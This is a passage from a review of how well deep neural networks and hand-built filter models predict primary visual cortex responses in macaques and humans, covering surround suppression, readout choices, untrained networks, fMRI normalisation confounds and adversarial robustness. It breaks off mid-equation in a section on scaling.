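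Recurrence may matter for the finer details of surround suppression. Miao and Tong (2024), in *Recurrence is needed to account for the sharper orientation-tuned surround suppression*, started from their earlier finding that suppression tolerates larger differences in orientation when the centre is horizontal or vertical than when it is oblique. AlexNet's intermediate layers showed suppression but no stable difference between these orientations. CORnet-RT, a recurrent network, showed orientation-tuned suppression on its first pass through the V1 stage, but the difference appeared only after recurrent processing. The comparison within CORnet-RT is more convincing than the comparison with AlexNet, because the two networks differ in other ways, including a normalization step that AlexNet lacks.

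### Networks fitted to V1 recordings

Data-driven networks are trained to match V1's actual responses, so if their surround suppression still differs from V1's, the choice of task cannot be the reason.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification*, compared two ways for such a network to use the surround. A convolution has fixed weights and needs several layers to reach far. Self-attention, the operation by which transformers combine all parts of an image, needs only one:

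outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is a list of features computed from position j, and the weight aᵢⱼ depends on how well the features at positions i and j match. The weights therefore change from image to image, which makes self-attention a natural candidate mechanism for suppression that depends on similarity.

Lin and colleagues found that networks with self-attention predicted macaque V1 neurons better than purely convolutional networks with the same number of parameters. Self-attention improved both the correlation between predicted and actual responses over all the test images and what they call peak tuning, which is how well the model captures a neuron's responses to the images that drive it most strongly. When they separated the sources of information, the local receptive field mattered most for the overall correlation, but the surround was essential for peak tuning. Self-attention worked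 best when the network learned the receptive field first and the influence of the surround afterwards. These results don't show that V1 uses anything like self-attention, since any mechanism that flexibly combines information from distant positions might do as well.

Lin and colleagues' paper also reproduces a poster by Shang Gao, Tianye Wang and others, who fitted convolutional networks to the responses of 1,689 macaque V1 neurons to between 30,000 and 50,000 natural images. They tested the models of the 279 best-predicted neurons with gratings of increasing size. Surround suppression appeared although the training images contained no gratings, and the distribution of suppression indices was very similar to the one Cavanaugh and colleagues had measured.

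A broader replication was less encouraging. *State-of-the-Art DNN Models of Primary Visual Cortex Only Partially Predict Results* (Prokop, 2026), a poster for the FENS Forum, a European neuroscience conference, describes a large set of classical V1 experiments on a leading data-driven model of macaque V1. The model learned from neurons' responses to natural images rather than from ImageNet labels, so ImageNet training did not cause its failures.

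Prokop and three co-authors found that the model reproduced trends seen in real neurons. It showed surround suppression that varied with contrast and orientation, a bias towards black stimuli, and a weak sensitivity to patterns defined by texture or contrast rather than brightness. But the effects and the variability of the responses were often several times smaller than in real neurons.

The two posters report effects of different sizes in fitted models, and the reason is unclear. Gao and colleagues tested only the neurons that their models predicted best, and the two teams used different models. The smaller effects would make sense if most of a neuron's response to photographs depends on what lies inside its receptive field, as Lin and colleagues' analysis suggests. A model can then predict those responses well while getting the strength of the surround badly wrong, because that error adds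 little to the training loss.

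## Do the networks predict V1 responses better than hand-built filters?

Two comparisons on macaque neurons gave opposite answers. In 2019 Cadena and colleagues found that features from an ImageNet network predicted V1 responses better than a generic bank of Gabor filters did. In 2021 Marques and colleagues found that a classical V1 model beat every network they tested with ordinary ImageNet training. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies used different classical models. Neither shows that ImageNet networks predict V1 better than a hand-built model with realistic filters and divisive normalization.

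### The case for the networks

Cadena and colleagues recorded from two awake macaques with a probe whose 32 recording sites spanned all the layers of V1. The monkeys looked at a fixed spot while images appeared over the neurons' receptive fields. The 7,250 images consisted of 1,450 greyscale photographs from ImageNet and four synthetic textures based on each photograph. Each image was 2° across, faded out towards its edge, and was shown for 60 milliseconds, with no gap before the next. This pace allowed for many images, but each was shown at most four times. It also left little time for feedback from later areas to affect the response.

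They isolated 262 neurons and kept the 166 for which the image accounted for at least 15% of the variance in spike counts. Even in this group the average was only 28.5%, and the rest was variation between repetitions of the same image. To allow for this, they scored models by the fraction of explainable variance explained:

FEV = 1 − (MSE − σ²) / (Var(y) − σ²)

Here y is the spike count, MSE is the model's mean squared error on images not used to fit it, and σ² is the noise variance estimated from the repetitions. Suppose a neuron's counts have a variance of 10, of which 7 is noise, and a model's mean squared error is 8.5. The model fails to explain 1.5 of the 3 units of variance that come from the images, so it scores 0.5, although it explains only 15% of the total variance. These numbers are close to the real ones. Unlike the correlation that Brain-Score uses, this measure penalizes predictions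 that have the right pattern but the wrong size.

The ImageNet network was VGG-19. For each neuron and each layer, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the units' responses and passed it through an exponential, which keeps the predicted firing rate positive:

r = exp(Σ wᵢφᵢ + b)

where φᵢ is the response of unit i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. In the layer that worked best, each neuron had 25,600 weights, several times the number of training images. The fit therefore included three penalties. One pushed most weights to zero, another made neighbouring weights similar, and the last encouraged each neuron to use only a few feature maps. With all three in place, 20 of the 256 maps carried 82% of the weight on average.

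They compared this with three other models. The simplest, a linear-nonlinear model, applies one linear filter per neuron, followed by an exponential. The Gabor filter bank has 5,544 fixed simple-cell and complex-cell features, whose weights are fitted. The data-driven network has three convolutional layers.

| Model | What the neural data determined | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|
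| Linear-nonlinear model | One filter per neuron | 16.3% |
| Gabor filter bank | Weights on fixed Gabor features | 45.6% |
| Data-driven network | Filters and weights | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | Weights on ImageNet features | 51.6% |

All the differences were statistically significant across the 166 neurons, but they varied widely in size. Replacing one linear filter with a bank of simple-cell and complex-cell features gained 29 percentage points, and replacing that bank with VGG-19 gained another 6. So most of the gain over a single linear filter came from classical ideas about V1, and the networks improved on those ideas by a moderate amount.

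Cadena and colleagues made the textures by matching the statistics of VGG-19's own features, which might have given VGG-19 an unfair advantage. They also fitted models to one type of image at a time, either the photographs or one of the four kinds of texture, and tested each model on every type. All the combinations worked about equally well, even when the training images were the crudest textures, which look much more like noise than like photographs. This makes an unfair advantage less likely but doesn't completely rule it out, because they ran the test on the two networks and not on the filter bank.

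### The best layer and the missing nonlinearity

VGG-19's first layer explained 31% of the explainable variance. The score rose steadily up to conv3_1, the fifth of the 16 convolutional layers, then fell steadily. Cadena and colleagues concluded that V1 is at least four nonlinear steps from the image, whereas the classical model puts it one or two steps away.

Receptive fields in VGG-19 grow with depth, so the fifth layer may have scored highest only because its receptive fields happened to be the right size for the chosen image scale. To check, the researchers enlarged and shrank the images, which changed the network's field of view from 6.4° to 4.25° and 9.55°. At each scale, the best layer was the one whose receptive fields were about the right size. The fifth layer at the original scale still had the highest score overall, but the fourth layer (conv2_2) came close to it on the smaller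 images. The control supports the choice of layer for VGG-19, but it also shows how strongly receptive field size affects the result.

Cadena and colleagues tested whether the neurons' tuning could explain what the networks capture that the filter bank misses. They showed Gabor patches of many orientations, frequencies and phases to their data-driven model of each cell, and used the model's output to estimate the cell's tuning width and its place on the scale from simple to complex. As expected, the filter bank's advantage over the linear-nonlinear model was greater for complex cells and for sharply tuned cells, but the networks' advantage over the filter bank was related to neither property.

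They inferred that the missing nonlinearity applies to most V1 cells, and suggested divisive normalization and sparse coding (the principle behind Olshausen and Field's algorithm) as candidates. The inference is reasonable, but they estimated tuning from a model that explains only half of the explainable variance, and did not check the estimates against responses to gratings shown to the monkeys. Errors in these estimates would make a real relationship harder to see.

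### The opposing result

Marques and colleagues compared the networks with the same two classical models as in their test of tuning properties, using the texture and noise images of the Brain-Score V1 benchmark.

| Model | Neural predictivity |
|---|---|
| Network with adversarial training | 0.43 ± 0.02 |
| Classical model with parameters from physiology, plus normalization | 0.40 ± 0.03 |
| Best network with standard ImageNet training | 0.36 ± 0.02 |
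| Copy of the 2019 Gabor filter bank | 0.30 ± 0.02 |

These scores average several measures, including regression and representational similarity analysis, so they are not percentages of variance and cannot be compared directly with the 2019 figures. The models' rankings are comparable, and the two groups' rankings agree on everything they both tested. The best standard network beat the filter bank in 2021, as VGG-19 had in 2019, but the 2021 comparison also included a new, better classical model.

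The classical model's lead over the best standard network is 0.04, little more than the variation between rounds of cross-validation. Selection also helped both sides somewhat, since the classical model was the best of 80 versions and the networks came from a pool of 736 candidates. These results suggest that standard networks have no clear advantage over a good classical model on these recordings. The adversarially trained network beat the classical model by 0.03, so how a network is trained may matter as much as whether the filters are learned or hand-built.

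### Why the comparisons disagree

Marques and colleagues thought the classical models were the main reason, and their scores support this. On the same neurons, with the same images and fitting method, one classical model scored 0.10 higher than the other. The best standard network differed from either classical model by less than that.

The 2019 filter bank could fall short in several ways. It has filters of three sizes, 0.17°, 0.31° and 0.60° across, and each size holds one, two or three cycles. The largest filters prefer about 1.7, 3.3 and 5 cycles per degree, and the smallest prefer about 6, 12 and 18. De Valois and colleagues found preferences between 0.5 and 15 cycles per degree near the centre of gaze, so the bank has no filters at the low end of that range and some above the high end. Its finest stripes have two pixels per cycle, the limit of what the images can represent. All the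 windows are round, and neighbouring copies of a filter are six pixels apart, so copies of the smallest filters don't overlap.

Cadena and colleagues chose these values by searching over many combinations and keeping the ones that predicted best on a validation set. Adding elongated windows did not help, presumably because the extra features made the fit harder. The models also received only the central 1.1° of each image, which leaves little room for low frequencies. But a search over regular grids cannot produce a set of filters with the mixture of shapes and frequencies that physiologists have measured.

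The copy may have been even weaker, because Marques and colleagues describe its eight filter orientations as 45° apart. Orientations repeat every 180°, so only four of the eight would be distinct. The 2019 paper does not give the original's spacing, so the description may be wrong, or the original may have worked the same way.

The better classical model differs from the copy in both its filter parameters and its normalization, so the 0.10 improvement cannot be attributed to either one alone. However, Marques and colleagues report that an earlier version with realistic parameters and no normalization explained V1 responses substantially better than unconstrained filters did, so realistic parameters seem to account for at least part of the improvement.

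The images may have favoured normalization in one study and not in the other. Those in the Brain-Score benchmark are 4° wide, large enough to cover most of the suppressive surrounds that Cavanaugh and colleagues measured near the centre of gaze. The 2019 images were at full strength only in the central 1°, and Cadena and colleagues gave this central part the same mean brightness and contrast in every image. Normalization matters most when overall contrast varies and the surround is stimulated, but these images varied little in contrast and barely stimulated the surround. A classical model with normalization might therefore have a smaller advantage on the 2019 recordings, though it could still gain from interactions between orientations inside the receptive field.

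The readout, meaning the method that turns a model's features into a predicted response, could change the ranking by itself. In the 2019 data, VGG-19's score fell from 52% to 33% when the researchers removed all three penalties, well below the filter bank's 45.6%. When they made every feature map share the same spatial weights, VGG-19 scored 45.5%, almost the same as the filter bank. A reasonable change in the readout can therefore lower the network's score by as much as its whole lead. The filter bank kept its own penalized readout throughout, so these results don't show how it would score with the other methods.

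The number of images affects how well the regression can map a model's features to neural responses. Each fit in the Brain-Score benchmark uses only about 283 images, against more than 4,000 in the 2019 study. The regression needs fewer images when a model's features already resemble V1 neurons, and more when a network layer has many irrelevant features. Cadena and colleagues found that VGG-19 did as well with a fifth of their images as with all of them, whereas the data-driven network needed the full set. But a fifth of their images is 1,450, about five times as many as each Brain-Score fit uses.

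Fitting the better classical model to the 2019 recordings with the 2019 readout would settle the matter, but Marques and colleagues did not do this. Until someone does, the filter parameters are the best-supported explanation for the disagreement, because they are part of the only difference that the researchers tested while holding the data fixed.

### Other recordings from macaque V1

Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, analysed the responses of 355 neurons in anaesthetised macaques to 270 natural photographs, each shown 20 times. They compared a two-layer data-driven network with features from five layers of VGG-16, a set of wavelets similar to Gabor filters, and a sparse-coding model. The data-driven network predicted the responses best.

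This is surprising given the 2019 finding that data-driven networks need more images than VGG-19 does, because this network learned from only about 180 images, with some others used to decide when to stop training. Each image was shown twenty times, which gave much cleaner responses and may have compensated for the small number of images. Lin and colleagues also found, in their own macaque recordings, that data-driven convolutional networks did as well as models built on pretrained features, and sometimes better. So VGG-19's small lead over a data-driven network in 2019 does not seem to be general.

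Kindel and colleagues also tested sparse coding, one of the candidates for the missing nonlinearity. Their sparse-coding model did worse than the data-driven network, which counts against sparse coding as a full explanation. However, their model had as many features as the image had pixels, while Cadena and colleagues had in mind an overcomplete version, with more features than pixels.

Scores depend heavily on which neurons a study includes. Kindel and colleagues did not exclude unreliable neurons from their dataset, and the network's noise-corrected correlation averaged 0.556 across all 355 neurons. Squaring that gives about 31%, compared with 49.8% for the 2019 data-driven network. For neurons that fired more than five spikes per second, the correlation was 0.69, which squares to about 48%.

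In *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that data-driven networks also predicted V1 responses to artificial patterns in awake macaques better than the standard Gabor-based models did. They analysed the networks' components and traced most of the advantage to the threshold on each unit's response and to convolution, neither of which requires a deep network.

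### How much nonlinearity does V1 need?

VGG-19 is poorly suited to counting V1's nonlinear steps, because its filters are only three pixels wide. With a field of view of 6.4°, a first-layer filter covers less than 0.09°, a small fraction of a V1 receptive field. The network needs several layers to cover as much of the image as one V1 neuron does, and each layer adds another nonlinear step whether or not V1 has one. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and would cover about 0.31° at the same scale.

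*Convolutional neural network models of neuronal responses in macaque V1* (Miao and Tong, 2023) argues from such models that nonlinear processing in V1 is limited. A conference abstract, *How many non-linear computations are required for CNNs* (2022), directly tests the claim from 2019. AlexNet's first convolutional layer predicted V1 better than its later layers did. The VGG-19 layer that predicted V1 best moved steadily earlier as the images got smaller, and a modified AlexNet matched VGG-19's predictions after only a few nonlinear steps. These results remove the argument for depth, but the networks still predicted V1 better than traditional Gabor models did.

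Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, came to a similar conclusion with data-driven networks. They worked mostly on mice but also fitted models to the responses of the 166 macaque neurons from the 2019 paper. A network with two convolutional layers explained 56% of the explainable variance, and a network with four layers did no better. The two-layer network's score is higher than both the 50% they give for the best earlier model and the 51.6% the 2019 paper reports for VGG-19.

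Du and colleagues then made the network smaller. It needed only 16 filters in the first layer, and these were Gabor-like stripes and spots with a contrasting surround, much as the classical account suggests. When one network served all the neurons, the second layer needed 320 feature maps. When they instead gave each neuron its own second layer, which they call a minimodel, the macaque neurons needed only about seven maps each, and the average score stayed at 56%. In this account, a V1 neuron adds up about seven features over a patch of the visual field between 0.15° and 0.8° across, and each feature combines the outputs of 16 simple filters.

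A minimodel is small enough to study one stage at a time, so Du and colleagues measured how consistently each stage responded to different samples of the same texture. In both species' models, consistency increased mainly at the final step, spatial pooling, and much less in the convolutional layers. The energy model of a complex cell also gets its tolerance for position from a final pooling step, but it pools over phase rather than over a patch of the image.

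In the mouse data, the two-layer networks outperformed an earlier design mainly because their readout could pool over a larger area. Similarly, a 2019 network may have had a less suitable readout and needed extra layers to achieve the same pooling. Du and colleagues did not test this explanation on the macaque neurons.

Judging by these results, the 2019 filter bank's weakness is probably in its second stage. It scored about 10 points less than the two-layer network on the same neurons, even though the network's first layer consists largely of filters that a classical modeller would recognise. The filter bank can add up simple-cell and complex-cell responses, but it doesn't apply another threshold to the sum before pooling over space. *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex*, a conference abstract, suggests the same for visual cortex in general. Its network learns only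 how to combine predefined wavelet filters, yet it rivals a conventional pretrained network in explaining neural responses.

The number of layers a study finds necessary also depends on its stimuli. *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization* uses a one-layer network with nine filters to predict macaque responses to artificial patterns, because earlier work on those data had found that more layers did not help. Natural images seem to require at least two layers. No model has come close to fully explaining V1 responses, and even the two-layer network leaves 44% of the explainable variance in the 2019 recordings unexplained.

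### HMAX and human V1

The latest evidence in favour of hand-built models comes from functional MRI (fMRI) responses in V1 from eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. In the May 2026 conference talk *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, Mendki, Srivastava and Soni used these data to compare modern networks with HMAX, a model Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published in 1999. HMAX alternates between matching the image to templates, starting with oriented filters, and keeping the strongest of several nearby responses.

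The modern networks did no better than HMAX. In representational similarity analysis HMAX was the best model, and when each unit had to match a voxel it was statistically indistinguishable from the best. The networks included some of the leading models of IT and some with mechanisms designed to imitate V1. For each model, Mendki and colleagues picked the layer that fitted V1 best on average across the eight people. This favours networks with many layers, which makes HMAX's result more impressive. The abstract gives no scores, so the size of the differences is unclear.

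This result contradicts the 2019 one less directly than it might appear to, because fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen instead of recording from neurons. These changes lag neural activity by several seconds. Each measurement covers a voxel, a block of tissue typically 1 to 3 mm across that contains tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. The signal also includes the effects of feedback from later areas, which the macaque experiment largely avoided by presenting images for only 60 milliseconds.

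Kay and colleagues (2013) modelled this kind of signal in early visual cortex. Their model passes the image through Gabor filters, applies divisive normalization, sums the contrast energy across the visual field, and compresses the total, so that doubling the energy less than doubles the response. Summing the energy discards most of the information about individual neurons.

Suppose a voxel contains four neurons, each of which fires 10 spikes per second to a different one of four orientations and none to the other three. A grating at any of these orientations produces a total response of 10 spikes per second. Four neurons with no orientation tuning, each firing 2.5 spikes per second to every grating, would produce the same total, even though their circular variance is 1 instead of 0. Real voxels contain slightly uneven mixtures of neurons, so they keep weak orientation preferences, but how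 sharply the neurons are tuned cannot be determined from the voxels' responses.

Voxels can show which part of the visual field a patch of cortex responds to, roughly which spatial frequencies drive it, and how its total activity varies across photographs. A model that measures local contrast at suitable scales should predict all of this well. HMAX's success therefore shows that newer networks have not improved on oriented filters and pooling as an account of V1's combined activity. The result leaves open whether HMAX would predict single neurons as well as VGG-19 or a minimodel does, because the nonlinear steps that distinguish those models may largely average out within a voxel.

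Model rankings based on fMRI can also be hard to interpret. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that a small network with random weights matched human V1 slightly better than the same network after conventional training.

Hand-built models have also continued to improve. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write a program of image filters whose parameters were all set explicitly in code rather than learned by gradient descent. Over 600 rounds, the agent revised the program based on how well each version predicted one set of fMRI responses. Most of the improvement came in the first nine rounds, when the agent arrived at Gabor filters of several sizes with divisive normalization, applied to brightness and colour.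 The final program also computed other features, such as how quickly the orientation of a contour changes.

On a second fMRI dataset, the program's predictions for early visual cortex had a correlation of 0.443 with the measured responses. The best of seven classical models, which included Gabor filters with normalization, reached 0.400. The program is easier to read than a trained network, but it was developed with 600 rounds of feedback from brain data, so it falls between a classical model and a data-driven one. It also shows a problem with the 2019 and 2021 comparisons, because a network that outperforms one hand-built model may not outperform the next.

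Single-neuron recordings with similar photographs would better test whether the human results carry over. *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* (Bao, Li and colleagues) describes recordings from V1, V2 and V4 in two macaques and uses them to link single neurons with human visual cortex and convolutional networks.

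## How much of the match comes from training on ImageNet?

Training a network to label ImageNet photographs makes it a modestly better model of V1 than it was with random weights, but some networks that are never given labels do better still. This fits poorly with the idea that V1 neurons have their tuning because it serves object recognition. If that idea is right, training a network to recognise objects should improve its match to V1, which is mostly the case, but training for other goals should also give a worse match than training for recognition, and it mostly doesn't.

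An untrained network has the same small filters, rectification and pooling as a trained one, and it applies each filter across the whole image. Only its filter weights are random. Any accuracy it has in predicting V1 responses comes from this architecture and from the regression that fits its units to neurons.

### AlexNet trained in different ways

In November 2026 Yerxa and colleagues compared versions of AlexNet on the 102 V1 neurons of the Brain-Score benchmark, using the usual 25-component regression and all 450 textures and noise images. The networks had nearly the same architecture, and the trained ones were all trained on ImageNet photographs, so they differed mainly in how they were trained. Each model's score comes from its best layer.

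| Rank on V1 | Model | Where its filters came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steerable pyramid | Designed by hand |
| 2 (roughly tied) | Adversarially trained AlexNet | ImageNet labels, with photographs altered to fool the network |
| 2 (roughly tied) | Layerwise AlexNet | ImageNet photographs without labels |
| 4 | Supervised AlexNet | ImageNet labels |
| 5 | Random AlexNet | No training |

Supervised training gave only a modest improvement over random weights. Adversarial training, which uses the same labels, gave a significantly larger one.

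The steerable pyramid beat every learned network by a wide margin. It filters the image at five scales and four orientations, then applies simple-cell and complex-cell nonlinearities. It has no divisive normalization and uses no parameters taken from recorded neurons. The successful classical model of 2021 had both, so the pyramid's result is stronger evidence for plain oriented filters.

Two details of the test may have helped the pyramid. The textures came from software that adjusts noise until its statistics match those of a photograph, and those statistics are computed from pyramid filters. The images were also shrunk to 112 pixels across for the networks but not for the pyramid. The textures probably gave the pyramid only a small advantage, because the models generally predicted V1's responses to the noise images about as well as its responses to the textures. An advantage from the shrinking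 is harder to rule out.

### Learning without labels, one stage at a time

The layerwise network's V1, V2 and V4 stages each learn independently, using eight-frame clips that pan and zoom across a photograph, and no error signal passes from a later stage to an earlier one. All three use the same kind of objective.

For each clip, a stage's responses in a small central region go through a small auxiliary network, and the software scales the result for each frame to a length of 1. It then averages over neighbouring frames: two for the V1 stage, four for V2 and all eight for V4. With the averages for many clips as the columns of a table C, the quantity that training minimises is

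loss = −‖C‖∗

where ‖C‖∗, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the table's singular values. Suppose there are two clips. If a stage responds identically to all the frames of a clip, and its responses to the two clips are at right angles, the norm is 2. If it responds in the same way to both clips, the norm falls to √2, or 1.41. If the clips stay at right angles but responses vary so much between frames that each average has a length of only 0.5, the norm is 1. Training therefore favours responses that are stable over a short time and differ between scenes.

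When Yerxa and colleagues let errors from later stages change earlier stages, the scores fell slightly in all three areas. They also fell in all three when only the last stage had an objective. If V1's tuning came from the demands of later processing, one might have expected the V1 stage's score to rise when that stage was trained to support later ones.

Another experiment varied the size of the training images and the amount of movement. Each stage predicted its brain area best when both the image size and the movement suited the size of its receptive fields. For the V1 stage, that meant small patches and little movement. The smallest patches were 33 pixels across, cut from photographs whose shorter side was 224 pixels. Few objects fit into such a patch, so the V1 stage can learn useful filters from images that often contain nothing to recognise.

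### Why random filters predict V1 neurons at all

The standard regression may hide much of the effect of training because it can combine thousands of units to predict one neuron. Combining enough random filters can approximate almost any filter.

An 11 × 11 greyscale filter is a list of 121 numbers, so, ignoring rectification, a weighted sum of 121 random filters at the same position can reproduce any such filter exactly, including a Gabor filter. A trained layer may already contain a suitable Gabor-like filter, in which case the regression needs only one unit. This version of AlexNet has only 64 filters in its first layer, so the regression on an untrained copy would also have to use units from neighbouring positions, and a V1 receptive field can be wider than one filter. The regression may therefore need hundreds of untrained units.

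Yerxa and colleagues tested this by limiting how many units the regression could use. They first fitted each neuron with the lasso, which minimises

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

where yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the measured and predicted responses to image i, and wⱼ is the weight on unit j. The second term makes every non-zero weight costly, so a larger λ leaves fewer units in the model. They tried 200 values of λ and kept the fits with close to the desired number of units. Because the lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, they then refitted those units with ridge regression, which penalises large weights but does not set them to zero. The number of units ranged from 5 to 1,000.

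With few units per neuron, the trained networks scored much higher than the random one in V1. The random network came close to the supervised one only when it could use hundreds of units for each neuron. So training makes individual units more like V1 neurons, and the score with no limit on units understates this effect. Pan and colleagues' experiments on surround suppression are consistent with this, since the orientation of the surround had no effect on the response in their untrained networks.

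The same reasoning may explain why random networks have done well in other studies. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* reports that Truzzi and Cusack showed in 2025 that convolutional networks with random weights predict responses in early visual cortex, provided the model is complex enough. A more complex random network gives the regression more features to combine. This result is evidence that the architecture and the fitting method together can predict responses well without training, but it provides little evidence about whether any one random unit is tuned like a neuron.

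### Did training make the match to human V1 worse?

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, which Nils Leutenegger first released in April 2026, went further and reported that an untrained network matched human V1 better than a trained one. The latest version includes a note that this central result is not robust. The reasons show how easily an analysis can create such a difference.

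Leutenegger trained networks with three convolutional layers on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, rather than on ImageNet. Leutenegger used four learning rules. Backpropagation, the standard method, works out how each weight contributed to the error. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights. Predictive coding reduces the errors that layers make in predicting one another. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) changes weights based on the relative timing of simulated spikes. These are mostly different ways of learning, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test different goals.

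Leutenegger enlarged the networks' input to 224 pixels, then used representational similarity analysis to compare each network's first layer with the fMRI responses of three people to 720 photographs. The untrained network scored 0.053, and the network trained with backpropagation scored 0.022.

Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, then repeated the comparison at six input sizes with a retrained set of networks. The smallest and largest gave these scores for V1:

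| Training | 32 pixels | 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| Backpropagation | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| STDP | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Predictive coding | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.015 | 0.009 |

The network trained with backpropagation and the untrained network scored equally well at the image size used for training. The untrained network scored higher only on larger images, mainly because the trained network's score fell. A filter three pixels wide covers about 9% of the width of a 32-pixel image but 1.3% of a 224-pixel one, so changing the resolution has much the same effect as changing the field of view. Leutenegger could not establish that this caused the difference. Fine detail in the larger images did not cause it, because the difference was just as large for photographs shrunk to 32 pixels and then enlarged.

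*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning Rules* (2026) followed similar networks through training, also with 224-pixel images. In the later experiments, backpropagation lowered the V1 score at that size, but at 32 pixels the score ended where it started. So whether backpropagation appears to reduce the match to V1 depends on the input size.

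All these scores are very low. Using only each photograph's average brightness in place of the network gave a score of 0.054, as high as the best network's, so we can't learn much about orientation tuning from this comparison.

In the most important correction, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced the untrained network's lead to how the analysis handled each voxel's average response. Some voxels respond more than others to every photograph, and this shared pattern can obscure the differences between responses to different photographs if the analysis doesn't remove it.

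Suppose two photographs produce exactly opposite patterns in three voxels, (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1). Their correlation is −1, so the dissimilarity, one minus the correlation, is 2, the maximum. Adding the same profile, (4, 0, −4), to both gives (5, −2, −3) and (3, 2, −5). Their correlation is 26/38, or 0.68, and the dissimilarity drops to 0.32. With a strong profile, the dissimilarities depend mostly on how strongly the whole area responds to each photograph. The untrained network's dissimilarities also depended heavily on overall response strength, more than the trained network's did, so the two tables looked alike for a reason that had little to do with tuning.

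Removing the profile from the original data cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset, with eight people and 515 photographs, the standard processing already removes the profile, and the trained network was ahead in all eight people. As Leutenegger predicted, leaving the profile in restored the untrained network's lead, which was 0.116. With a different measure of distance, the untrained network kept a small lead in the first dataset but not in the second. The profile does not explain that lead, because a common profile cannot affect this measure.

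Ridge regression gives each voxel its own constant, which absorbs the profile. With this method, the trained network did better than the untrained one in both datasets. In the larger dataset, with features averaged over a 4 × 4 grid, the median correlations with V1 voxels were 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. A simple baseline that measured only local brightness and contrast reached 0.417. Much as in the macaque data, training gave a modest gain, and a simple hand-built description did better than either network.

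Those networks were trained on CIFAR-10, but Leutenegger also tested six architectures, from AlexNet to a vision transformer, with and without ImageNet training. In the larger dataset, the trained version of each architecture had a higher similarity score, by 0.005 to 0.057.

### Robustness and coarse features

Training on labels seems to produce a better V1 model when it also makes the network resistant to small changes in the image. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) studied this in 40 networks, 14 of them trained for robustness, using Cadena and colleagues' recordings from 166 macaque neurons.

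Adversarial training replaces the usual loss L with the worst loss that a small change δ to the image can cause:

minimise over θ: average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ no larger than ε ]

where x is a photograph, y its label, θ the network's weights and ε the limit on the change. Before each adjustment of the weights, the software searches for a δ that does the most damage.

This probably discourages units that prefer fine stripes, because natural photographs have much less contrast in fine detail than in coarse structure. Suppose the coarse stripes in a photograph have a strength of 10 and the fine stripes a strength of 1. For a unit tuned to the fine stripes to respond as strongly as one tuned to the coarse stripes, its weights must be ten times as large. If the coarse unit's response is 10, a change of strength 1 designed to fool the network can then alter the fine unit's response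 by 10 but the coarse unit's by only 1.

Kong and colleagues measured the preferred spatial frequencies of units in each network's most V1-like layer. The ordinary networks had far too many units that preferred the finest stripes tested, at 8.75 cycles per degree. Robust networks had fewer, though still too many. Adversarial training raised similarity to macaque V1 from 0.763 to 0.817 in ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 in ResNet-18, on a measure like the one behind the property scores. The ResNet-18 gain is smaller than the spread between repeated simulated experiments.

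Kong and colleagues set every network's field of view to 6.4°. A larger field of view would lower every unit's preferred spatial frequency, so it might give an ordinary network some of the benefit of adversarial training.

Across the 40 networks, robustness, measured as accuracy on altered photographs, correlated at 0.772 with how well a network predicted V1 neurons. The spatial frequency score correlated at 0.663 with V1 prediction and at 0.544 with robustness. Some of these correlations may reflect only the difference between the robust group and the other networks. Comparing networks with the same architecture avoids this problem, and for both ResNets the robust version predicted the neurons significantly better.

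Kong and colleagues had started from a theory about how responses vary across a population of neurons. If one sorts the independent patterns of variation from largest to smallest, the variance of the nth is roughly proportional to n^(−α). The hundredth pattern has a hundredth of the first's variance when α = 1, but a tenth when α = 0.5, so with the lower value more of the population's activity represents fine details. In theory, a value below 1 lets tiny changes in an image cause very large changes in the response. Kong and colleagues found a value close to 1 in macaque V1, though from only 166 neurons. The networks' values were well below 1, and adversarial training raised them slightly. But across networks, α was only weakly related to robustness, and the relationship depended on which regression they used to choose the layer.

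They suggested that V1's preference for moderate spatial frequencies may exist because it protects vision from small disturbances. This competes to some extent with the explanation that V1's tuning serves object recognition. The robust networks learned from the same labels as the ordinary ones, so the labels cannot account for the difference between them. The better V1 match also does not come with better recognition in general. In Yerxa and colleagues' tests on distorted photographs, the adversarially trained AlexNet got 39.1% right and the ordinary one 43.4%.

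### More training, larger networks

If object recognition shaped V1, one might hope that networks would match V1 better as they learned from more photographs. Gokce and Schrimpf found that V1 benefits less from scale than any other area they tested. They fitted curves to the scores of their 600 models, and for the average neural score the curve was

S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

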